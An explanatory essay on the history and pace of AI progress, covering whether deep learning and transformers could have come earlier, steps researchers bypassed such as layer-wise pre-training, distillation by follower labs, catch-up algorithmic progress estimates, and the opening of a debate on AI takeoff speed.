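Independent discovery is good evidence that ideas depend on what is already known, and that cleverness alone isn't enough to reach them. It is much weaker evidence that discoveries must come in a fixed order. Newton approached calculus through motion and Leibniz through sums and differences, so people can reach the same result by different routes.

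### How far the simulations apply to people who plan

Arthur and Polak acknowledge that inventors rarely combine parts at random or work from a posted list of needs. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, questions his theory's predictive power and describes the simulation as a standard kind of genetic algorithm. The criticism is fair if anyone hopes to use the theory to predict which steps AI research needs or how long they will take, because those answers depend on the list of needs, and nobody has such a list for AI.

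People can also plan several steps ahead. Lenski and colleagues wrote a program for EQU using just 19 instructions, although none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it. An engineer can likewise design an 8-bit adder directly, and can build a full adder for it even if nobody wants one for its own sake. Researchers therefore don't need an outside reward for every intermediate step if they can see where it leads and someone will fund them until they get there.

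But planning replaces trial and error only where people understand the problem. The engineer knows that each column of an addition can produce a digit to carry, the idea behind the full adder. She can skip the slow search for that circuit because she already has the knowledge the search would have supplied. The team that wrote the EQU program also knew exactly what a correct answer looked like.

AI researchers often lack both advantages. They can't calculate in advance which changes to a network will improve it, so they try many at small scale and keep the ones that work, which is closer to what the simulations do. They still have better information to guide them than they would in a random search, because they can ask why an experiment failed, borrow ideas from other fields and compare trends across model sizes. So they should be able to cross larger gaps than Arthur and Polak's program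 could, though the simulations can't show how much larger.

Planning also helps with some kinds of prerequisite more than others. A wealthy sponsor with a convincing theory can pay for a project before it has any useful intermediate products, and a good theory can help people recognise an idea whose benefits haven't appeared yet. A missing chip or dataset is harder to overcome, because someone has to make it or find a substitute. Planning can't remove a logical prerequisite, but a planner who knows what is missing can start working on it instead of waiting for someone to need it for another purpose.

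## Could neural networks and language models have come earlier?

To test whether the field lacked ideas, computing power or data, researchers can keep one of these at its old level and use modern versions of the others. Several people have tried this with neural networks, some by rebuilding an old system and others by calculating what an old computer could have trained.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

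In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. This was one of the earliest practical uses of backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards through a network to find how each weight should change. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across each whole picture. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

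Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 system in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original. The original pictures are probably lost, so he shrank digits from a similar collection, and he had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

He then changed the methods one after another, leaving the pictures and the size of the network almost untouched:

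| Methods, each added to those above | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 version | 82 |
| A loss function designed for sorting into categories | 87 |
| A modern optimiser | 72 |
| Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, with simpler units | 32 |

Dropout switches off random units during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the overall fall of about 60% is too large to be. Most of that fall came from shifting the pictures, which takes a few lines of code. LeCun's workstation could have run the final version too, though training would have taken nearly 12 days.

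Karpathy also tried giving the network more pictures:

| Test digits misread | 7,291 pictures | 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Better methods helped more than having seven times as much data did. Karpathy points out that extra pictures would not have made the finished network slower to use. But they would have made training much slower. His run with 50,000 pictures and the old methods went through them 100 times. That is about 30 times as much computation as the original training, and would have taken three months on the workstation.

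After that he ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer couldn't match the convolutional network at this size, and he concluded that any further large gain would have needed a bigger network and so a bigger computer.

Karpathy knew which changes were worth trying. For a researcher in 1989, testing a hundred ideas at up to 12 days each could have taken about three years on the workstation, compared with about ten hours on the laptop. The 60% therefore measures how much better a 1989 computer could have done with the right methods, which is a much larger improvement than anyone using it was likely to find.

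### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

The same gap between running a method and finding it is far wider for language models. The blogger Dynomight asked why nobody built GPT-2, the model OpenAI released in 2019, in 2005. From 2004 to 2008 the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for $290 million. By November 2005 it could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training GPT-2 took about 10²¹, so:

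10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

The number of operations needed for training is uncertain. Dynomight gives four estimates between 1.9 × 10²⁰ and 2.5 × 10²¹, which give training times of 8 to 103 days. The calculation also assumes that the machine ran at its quoted speed, but training software usually falls well short of that. At a third of the quoted speed, the run would have taken about four months, which is slow but still possible.

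Plenty of text existed by 2007, when Google's n-gram team was using up to two trillion tokens, though a reader of the post doubted that anyone could have collected enough. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of pages linked on Reddit, which only opened in 2005, and nobody had sorted the earlier text as conveniently.

The bigger problem is finding a working recipe, because a computer can be powerful enough for the final run but much too slow for the search. In 2005 nobody knew about transformers or the optimiser that trains them. If finding the recipe had taken 100 full-size runs, BlueGene/L would have needed 4,130 days, or a little over 11 years. The last run would have ended in early 2017, a few months before Google's researchers published the transformer. IBM later doubled the machine's speed, which would roughly halve the wait.

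But researchers don't normally search for new methods with full-size runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into the published experiments behind 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which BlueGene/L could have performed in 40 hours. About half of the innovations needed less compute than training GPT-2 did.

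Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and the earlier work that each paper built on. If that missing work used 100 times as much compute as the transformer paper, BlueGene/L would have needed about five and a half months to run it. The 11 years is therefore closer to the time a very inefficient search would take than to the minimum.

Even the search that needed less compute would have taken months on a machine that the US government had bought for nuclear weapons research. Dynomight compares this with the decision in 1961 to go to the Moon, when engineers knew roughly what a landing would require and everyone could see that success would be spectacular. In 2000, by contrast, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what it would cost, or how good they might become.

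Dynomight imagines survivors of a disaster who rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember only that 10²¹ operations can turn a huge pile of text into a useful text generator. He thinks they would build one earlier than we did. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because even without knowing any of the techniques we lacked in 2005, they would have a reason to fund the search for them that we didn't have.

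### GPT-4 on gaming cards and a transformer on a minicomputer

Epoch AI did a similar calculation for 2012, using a simulator of how chips share work during training. It looked for the largest run that GTX 580s, the gaming cards used to train AlexNet, could finish in three months without spending too much time waiting for data. That run would take about 10²⁶ operations on 16 million cards, which would cost roughly $5 billion. By comparison, the chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $400 million.

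The simulated run is five times larger than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 might have taken about three million cards and $1 billion. Neither that sum nor the $5 billion for the simulated run includes the computers around the cards or the electricity, and some of the delays in the simulation are guesses. The $5 billion was more than half the market value of Nvidia, which made the cards. No law of physics ruled the project out, but a sponsor would have had to spend that money on a kind of model that nobody had yet trained.

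An even older machine can train a transformer if the transformer is small enough. *ATTN/11*, by the programmer dbrll, is a transformer written for the PDP-11, a minicomputer from the 1970s. It has 1,216 parameters, fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and learns in five and a half minutes to reverse a string of eight digits. It isn't a language model, and it lacks the feed-forward layers that do much of the computation in an ordinary transformer.

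The PDP-11 demonstration shows that the computers of the 1970s could carry out the mathematics of attention. But its task, reversing eight digits, needed only a few lines of ordinary code, so it would have given the machine's owner no reason to buy a bigger one. The demonstration also depended on hindsight. The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Hand-tuning and integer arithmetic removed most of that time, but dbrll first worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer.

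Hacker News user adwn made a bolder claim, taking a language model that runs on a Pentium II, a home-computer chip from the 1990s, as proof that "we were held back by ideas", not by hardware. A reply correctly objected that training a model takes far more computation than running it. The calculations for BlueGene/L and the GTX 580 are therefore better evidence than old computers running new models.

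### Which of AlexNet's inputs came last?

Every ingredient of AlexNet has a known date. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces three of them: convolutional networks, Nvidia's CUDA software, and the ImageNet image dataset.

The network design was the oldest of AlexNet's ingredients. A 1986 paper popularized backpropagation, LeCun's digit reader followed in 1989, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his technology to process cheques. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters, but its design was otherwise much the same.

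In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which lets programmers use graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Investors were unimpressed, and few people used it at first. Geoffrey Hinton's group used it in 2009 to train a neural network to recognise speech. Hinton then told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards and asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

ImageNet came last, also in 2009. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project at Princeton and then Stanford, had planned to pay undergraduates to select and label the pictures, until she and a student calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for hiring people to do small tasks, had opened a couple of years earlier, and using it cut the time to two years. The finished collection had 14 million pictures.

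AlexNet followed three years later. Hand-designed features won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, though everything a neural network needed was already on sale or free to download. By September 2012, a Swiss laboratory had won four smaller image contests with DanNet, a similar network that also ran on graphics cards. The method was therefore working before AlexNet, but AlexNet won on such a large test, and by such a wide margin, that other researchers could hardly ignore it.

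Which ingredient was missing also depends on who was doing the research. Two GTX 580 cards running at full speed for five and a half days perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. BlueGene/L could have done that in about an hour and a half in 2005, so its owners lacked only the labelled pictures, while a university laboratory at the time also lacked affordable computing.

More money could have made the labelled pictures available sooner, by paying more people to share the 18 years of labelling. But few researchers wanted such a dataset. A mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far", and most researchers in her field were working with small collections and didn't expect their algorithms to benefit from large ones.

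Karpathy gives most of the credit for AlexNet to engineers who weren't working on it. They made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and they built Google Image Search and Mechanical Turk, which supplied the candidate images and the labels for its training data. He calls such work the "dark matter" of progress, and he found it hard to name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. This is a good explanation of why AlexNet didn't appear in 2002, but a weaker one of why it appeared in 2012 rather than 2010, when the infrastructure was nearly the same.

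### Ideas nobody could yet show to be useful

Residual connections have a longer gap between the idea and its success. Backpropagation sends an error signal back through the layers, and each layer can weaken it. If every layer passes on 80% of the signal, about 41% survives four layers, but only about 0.001% survives fifty. A residual connection fixes this by adding a layer's input *x* to its output:

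y = x + f(x)

The slope of *y* is then 1 + f′(x), so the signal can get past the layer even when f′(x) is tiny. ResNet, a very deep network from Microsoft, popularized the technique in December 2015.

Credit for residual learning is disputed. Schmidhuber's *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) presents a timeline of earlier work, including his own group's. His student Sepp Hochreiter diagnosed the fading signal in 1991, and the group's Highway Networks came out seven months before ResNet. The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* describes ResNet as a Highway Network whose gates are always open. It also describes older "short-cut connections", which Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock used in 1988.

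However the argument is settled, residual connections existed in some form for more than 20 years before they became standard. One possible reason is that early networks were too shallow to need them. By the arithmetic above, a four-layer network loses little of its signal, so a residual connection would barely help, and hardly anyone in the 1980s had the computing power to train fifty layers. Karpathy left residual connections out of his modernised digit reader because they matter mainly in much larger networks.

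Attention has a similar history. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system in which one network writes into the weights of another. For each item it sees, it produces a key *k* and a value *v*, which are both lists of numbers, and adds their product to a table of weights *W*. Reading the table with a query *q* then gives:

W·q = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q)

Each stored value therefore counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. A transformer computes nearly the same sum, but first passes each match through an exponential and rescales the results to add up to one.

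Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that the old system is equivalent to "linearised" attention, which leaves out the exponential. Schmidhuber is hardly neutral here, but *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and others with showing a similar equivalence in 2016.

The differences are important. The exponential lets one strong match outweigh many weak ones. An ordinary transformer also keeps every earlier key and value, whereas the older system adds them all into a table of fixed size, which can hold only so much before the entries interfere. Schlag and colleagues found the same limit in some newer versions. In *Five Months in Munich*, the blogger akmaier rejects both the claim that transformers "were simply invented in 1991" and the view that the earlier work was only a vague precursor. That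 seems fair, because the central operation existed about 25 years early, but not in the form that later worked so well at scale.

### What held the field back?

Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, concludes from cases like these that researchers had plenty of ideas, including the right ones, but lacked the results to tell the right ideas from the wrong ones. Good techniques would have produced results on existing supercomputers impressive enough to justify the computing time, but nobody could find those techniques without first running many failed experiments on the same expensive machines. On this account, the search had to wait until computing became cheap enough for people with almost no funding to fail repeatedly.

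Gwern adds that neural networks, which learn nearly everything from data, did badly when data and compute were scarce, so they lost to methods with more human knowledge built in. Funding then went to those methods, which made neural networks look even worse. On this view, neural networks could not realistically have triumphed in the 1970s, and inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference.

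What people said at the time gives this some support. According to *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave up on neural networks after the 1950s because he couldn't afford a few million neurons. The roboticist Hans Moravec used hardware trends to forecast, decades ahead, that computing cheap enough for crude prototypes would arrive in the 2010s. *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats this as a success. The forecast is impressive because he needed no knowledge of future algorithms, but it is only one forecast, and people remember it because it came true.

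Other people think that researchers' time was scarcer than computing power. *Implementing old methods more vigorously*, a comment on an online forum, describes a scenario in which the researchers of 2008 have today's computers but still need many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking of experiments, writing the code and understanding the results takes longer than waiting for the computer. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that he had been surprised by how late deep learning arrived, which suggests he did not think hardware had determined the timing.

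Karpathy's digit reader is a problem for the strongest form of Gwern's view. Researchers could have tried shifting the pictures by a pixel on the computers of 1989, and it would have removed a large share of the errors at once, so in this case they lacked only the idea. A digit reader that made 60% fewer mistakes would have sold more cheque-reading machines and might have kept a few more people in the field, but it would not have made anything like AlexNet possible.

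The computer scientist Sara Hooker emphasises luck. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, even if a rival is just as good. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly and graphics chips happened to do quickly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Software mattered too, because AI researchers favoured the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, which were good at logic but clumsy for neural networks.

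Hooker and Gwern agree that neural networks could not succeed without suitable hardware, but they disagree about whether it had to take so long. On Gwern's account, the date depended on the price of computing in general, which fell steadily for reasons unrelated to AI, while on Hooker's it depended on which chips people chose to build. Companies tried to make chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but there were too few buyers to support them. Video games eventually created enough demand for chips that could also run neural networks. If a different product had needed fast parallel arithmetic ten years sooner, neural networks might have come sooner too. Some other method may be held back today because no existing chip suits it. Hooker suggests capsule networks, an alternative approach to computer vision that runs tolerably on ordinary processors and very slowly on AI chips.

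Hardware explains the timing of the transformer less well than that of AlexNet. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer clearly beat the LSTM even in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations. A good desktop computer in 2005 could perform a few billion operations a second, so someone who knew the design could have made that comparison in days or weeks. Training text and backpropagation were also available. By this measure, the transformer was possible about 12 years before it appeared, whereas AlexNet came only three years after ImageNet.

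*You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches how someone might have reasoned their way to transformers, starting from n-gram models and fixing one weakness at a time. Representing words as lists of numbers lets a model treat similar words alike, wider and wider filters let distant words interact, and attention makes those interactions depend on the words themselves. The last step is the hardest to motivate, and even by this account, the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error.

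Even so, the imaginary inventor of 2005 would have had a hard time convincing anyone. At that size, both networks predict text so badly that an ordinary n-gram model might well have looked better. The inventor would have needed to notice that the transformer's lead grew with scale, and then persuade someone to pay for a run thousands of times larger by extrapolating from that trend. Kaplan and colleagues didn't publish a chart that made such an argument credible until 2020.

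## Steps that researchers went around

Karpathy and Dynomight examined whether some discoveries could have come sooner. Other evidence comes from steps that researchers took and thought essential until someone got the same result without them.

### Training a network one layer at a time

For years researchers got poor results from most networks with more than a few layers. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explains that such networks are very sensitive to their random starting weights, so bad ones could ruin the training. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group found a way to set good starting weights, and interest in deep networks revived.

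The method, greedy layer-wise pre-training, builds a network from the bottom up. The first layer learns to model patterns in the raw data, without any labels. The second layer learns to model the first layer's outputs, and so on. Each layer has a clear target of its own, so no error signal has to travel through the whole stack. Only afterwards do researchers add labels and adjust all the layers together. (Language models also go through something called pre-training, but all their layers learn at once.)

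*Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) compares networks of different depths and finds that layer-wise pre-training lowered error rates and let researchers train somewhat deeper networks before training became too difficult. In June 2012, *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* still advised that pre-trained networks usually did better on new data than networks started from random weights. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn without layer-wise pre-training.

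Two simple changes had made the extra stage unnecessary. The first was to the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. Older networks often used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than one quarter. The error signal is multiplied by that slope at every layer, so over eight layers it could shrink to 1/65,536 of its size unless large weights made up for it. AlexNet's units output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope is then exactly one for every active unit, so multiplying by it doesn't shrink the signal.

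The other change was to the starting weights. If a unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with variance *s*², the variance of the signal changes by a factor of about *n·s*² at each layer. Over 20 layers, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the variance to about a millionth of its original size, and a factor of 2 increases it about a millionfold. Setting *s*² to 1/*n* keeps the variance steady. AlexNet's kind of unit needs 2/*n* instead, because about half of them output zero. This change takes one line of code and could provide much of the benefit of a long training stage.

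*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) stated that pre-training was no longer necessary for the best results, and credited better starting weights, better optimisers and convolutional designs. But it also reviewed studies in which pre-training still gave an advantage, so the step became optional some time before researchers stopped using it.

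Deep networks need a usable error signal in every layer, and pre-training was one way to get it. Convolutional networks had worked without pre-training since LeCun's digit reader in 1989. Still, pre-training may have been necessary to get anyone to work on its replacement. Its results in 2006 drew people back to deep networks, and Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out better starting weights in 2010 while trying to explain why training from random weights had gone so badly.

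### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating people. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), it studied 30 million moves by expert players before improving by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that AI research has long aimed to "bypass this step", since human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

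After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took this as a sign that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, with residual connections like those in ResNet, so the score alone can't establish that.

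The program needed something to replace its human teachers, and it used search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the method for AlphaZero, a more general version that could also learn chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. A network takes in a position and produces *p*, a probability for each move, and *v*, a forecast of the result. A search then plays out many continuations, favouring moves that look good to the network and that it has not yet tried often. The share of continuations that start with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

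l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The first term penalises bad forecasts, the middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the last, scaled by a constant *c*, discourages large weights.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and spends 60% of its continuations on that move. Training then moves the network's probability towards 60%. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

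Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game and played 100-game matches at one minute a move:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a champion program | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The chess result is less one-sided than it looks, because most games were draws and Stockfish had only a small memory for storing positions and couldn't spend longer on hard moves. Still, AlphaZero didn't lose a game, even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

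Computing power replaced much of what human games had provided. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to produce AlphaZero's practice games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, so the practice games alone took about 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes Silver saying that "algorithms matter much more" than data or computation. It also contrasts AlphaGo Zero's four processors with its predecessor's 48, but AlphaGo Zero used those four to play a match, so the figure leaves out training.

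Both programs also used methods from AlphaGo, including convolutional networks that judge positions, a search guided by those networks, and improvement through self-play. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically, and it reused them in AlphaZero for all three games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had already learned from scratch through self-play in the early 1990s. AlphaGo's contribution was to show that networks could judge Go positions well enough to justify the computation they required.

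Some of AlphaGo's other supposed advantages turned out to be unnecessary. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, and AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both used this to get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks these symmetries, so AlphaZero did not use them, even in Go.

The shortcut depends on exact rules, which let a computer play millions of games without a board or an opponent, and on results that nobody can dispute. A program learning to treat patients has neither exact rules nor indisputable results to learn from.

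### Speech without phonemes and language without grammar

Speech recognisers used to need a pronunciation dictionary, in which experts had written out each word as a string of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. They still needed it after deep networks replaced the old bell curves. Alex Graves and others had proposed a way round it in 2006, called connectionist temporal classification. For each slice of audio, a network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank. Software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "cc-aaa-t" and "c-a-tt" both become "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the strings that reduce to the right transcript. Nobody has to list the sounds in a word or mark where each one begins.

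In 2014 Graves and Navdeep Jaitly tested such a network on newspaper text read aloud. On its own it got 27.3% of the words wrong. Adding a list of permitted words reduced this to 21.9%, and a trigram model reduced it to 8.2%. The network worked without phonemes, but it relied heavily on information about which words were likely to follow one another, since English spelling can't be worked out from sound alone.

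Later systems learned more of this from transcripts, but they needed far more of them. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio, about 2,200 times the 309 hours Seide's team used for its deep network in 2011.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He argued that a program would need an enormous stock of such facts before it could learn much by reading. Researchers later trained language models on text without first giving them a grammar or a database of facts, and the models still learned to write grammatical sentences and answer questions about the world.

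In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered approximate diagrams of sentence structure from the internal values of BERT, an early transformer that had never seen such a diagram in training. The model had learned something like a grammar from text that people wrote for other reasons. The case for dispensing with stored facts is weaker. Language models still make things up, and developers now often connect them to a search engine or database, so a resource like Lenat's is back in use as an optional addition.

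### Followers who skip the search

A laboratory can also skip a step that somebody else has already taken. Most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and a follower who knows which experiment succeeded can skip many of the failed ones. Even knowing only that something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had made little information public.

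Reasoning models spread in the same way. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of the followers, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. But copying still costs money, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

Followers can go further by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers and worked problems. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, in The Straits Times, describes a project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training an Alibaba model.

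According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. That saved 97% of the compute for anyone who already had the teacher, but training both models took 103% of the compute needed for the teacher alone.

Smaller students also learn less. DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with these results on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

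| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. A distilled model may do well on the tests its developers had in mind and worse on other tasks. A leader can also keep its best model private. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually still needs reinforcement learning.

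People disagree about how much of China's recent progress came from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of those companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with about an eleventh of the processor time, but the two models differed in chips, design and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

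### How quickly do followers catch up?

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tries to measure the followers' advantage. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability had been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Most estimates of how much improved methods help the leaders range from a factor of about 3 to 6 a year, though they largely leave out improvements in post-training.

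The method uses the first model to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an average of ten tests) and each later model that reached that score with less training compute than any before. A straight line is fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates, and its slope gives the yearly improvement. Repeating this for scores five points apart gave a median improvement of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

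The individual lines vary enormously:

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | about 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |

The 30,000 is absurd as a rate of invention. xAI's Grok 3, a model that used a great deal of compute for its ability, set the starting point for that line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less. Nobody had made algorithms ten times better in that week. (MIRI gave the line for a score of 50 no weight in its average, because it rests on two models.)

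Comparing two models from the same company is a better check. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens to answer the same questions, so some of the compute saved in training was used in answering.

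Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that such widely spread results showed the method was unreliable, and that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving them. MIRI's author removed both models and got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and Shah withdrew the second objection. He also objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained with popular tests in mind, and that the questions leak into training text over time. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low a figure for catching up.

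MIRI's author and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of 65 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in September 2025. MIRI's author expected some model to reach that score within a year using a twentieth as many operations, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. That year has passed, but a fair test requires the index as it stood in 2025, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicted that the mix of tests would change.

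Epoch AI also distrusts trends fitted to only a few models. Its best guess is that all improvements in training software together amount to a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50. After weighing other evidence, MIRI's author settled on a factor of 20, with a range of 2 to 200. The ranges overlap so much that the two hardly disagree, and the case for a rate above 3 is stronger than the case for any particular number.

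If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that budget never grows, it will match the leader's present model after 12 × ln 10 / ln *r* months, where *r* is the yearly gain. That is about 25 months if *r* is 3, ten months if it is 16, and seven if it is 57. Epoch AI finds a shorter gap in practice, with the best openly downloadable models trailing the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. But followers' budgets do grow, and some followers have more than a tenth of the leader's compute.

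None of this measures how fast anyone could move ahead. MIRI's figure deliberately includes distilled models, because real followers use them, so part of the gain depends on a leader having paid to train the teacher model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly suggests that the threefold yearly fall in running costs, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, comes mostly from distilling better and better leading models into small ones. If the leaders stopped improving their models, this source of savings would eventually run out.

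### A step on one path or on every path

A forecaster in 2010 might have listed better layer-wise pre-training as a milestone on the way to useful deep networks. The field had been using this method, but AlexNet succeeded without it. "A usable error signal in every layer" would have been a correct milestone, because every deep network trained by backpropagation needs one. Likewise, "a source of good moves" would have been a correct milestone for Go, since either human experts or a search with enough computing power could supply them.

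The broader wording is less likely to be wrong, but it's also less useful for forecasting. Someone waiting for "a usable error signal" wouldn't know what to look for or how long it will take to arrive, and a requirement broad enough to apply to every research path may already have been met without anyone noticing.

A step can be necessary for the field but unnecessary for most of the laboratories in it. Somebody had to find out that training models to reason at length would work, but after OpenAI had done so, DeepSeek didn't need to repeat the whole search. Forecasts should therefore assume that laboratories behind the leader will have to do much less searching than the leader does.

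These examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the shortcuts that worked. Nobody keeps a list of the steps that researchers tried to skip but couldn't. For instance, no one has yet built a capable general-purpose language model without text written by people, even though AlphaZero made the idea tempting. Perhaps such a model can't be built without that text, or perhaps nobody has found a substitute. Until 2017, researchers were similarly unsure whether a strong Go program needed to learn from human games.

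## Can a new idea jump ahead of the trend?

Researchers can find a shortcut without speeding up their field. A network that learns without layer-wise pre-training, or a speech recogniser that works without phonemes, may arrive when the trend in past results would have predicted. Since at least 2008, forecasters have argued about whether one new idea could put AI years ahead of its trend.

### Does a weaker version come first?

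In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. It now takes about 25 years to double. He expected that if AI transformed the economy, the change would start slowly enough for people to notice and react.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will be able to build a very powerful one. When many people are trying to make something useful, they build the weaker version as soon as it's worth having and then compete to improve it. He still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate.

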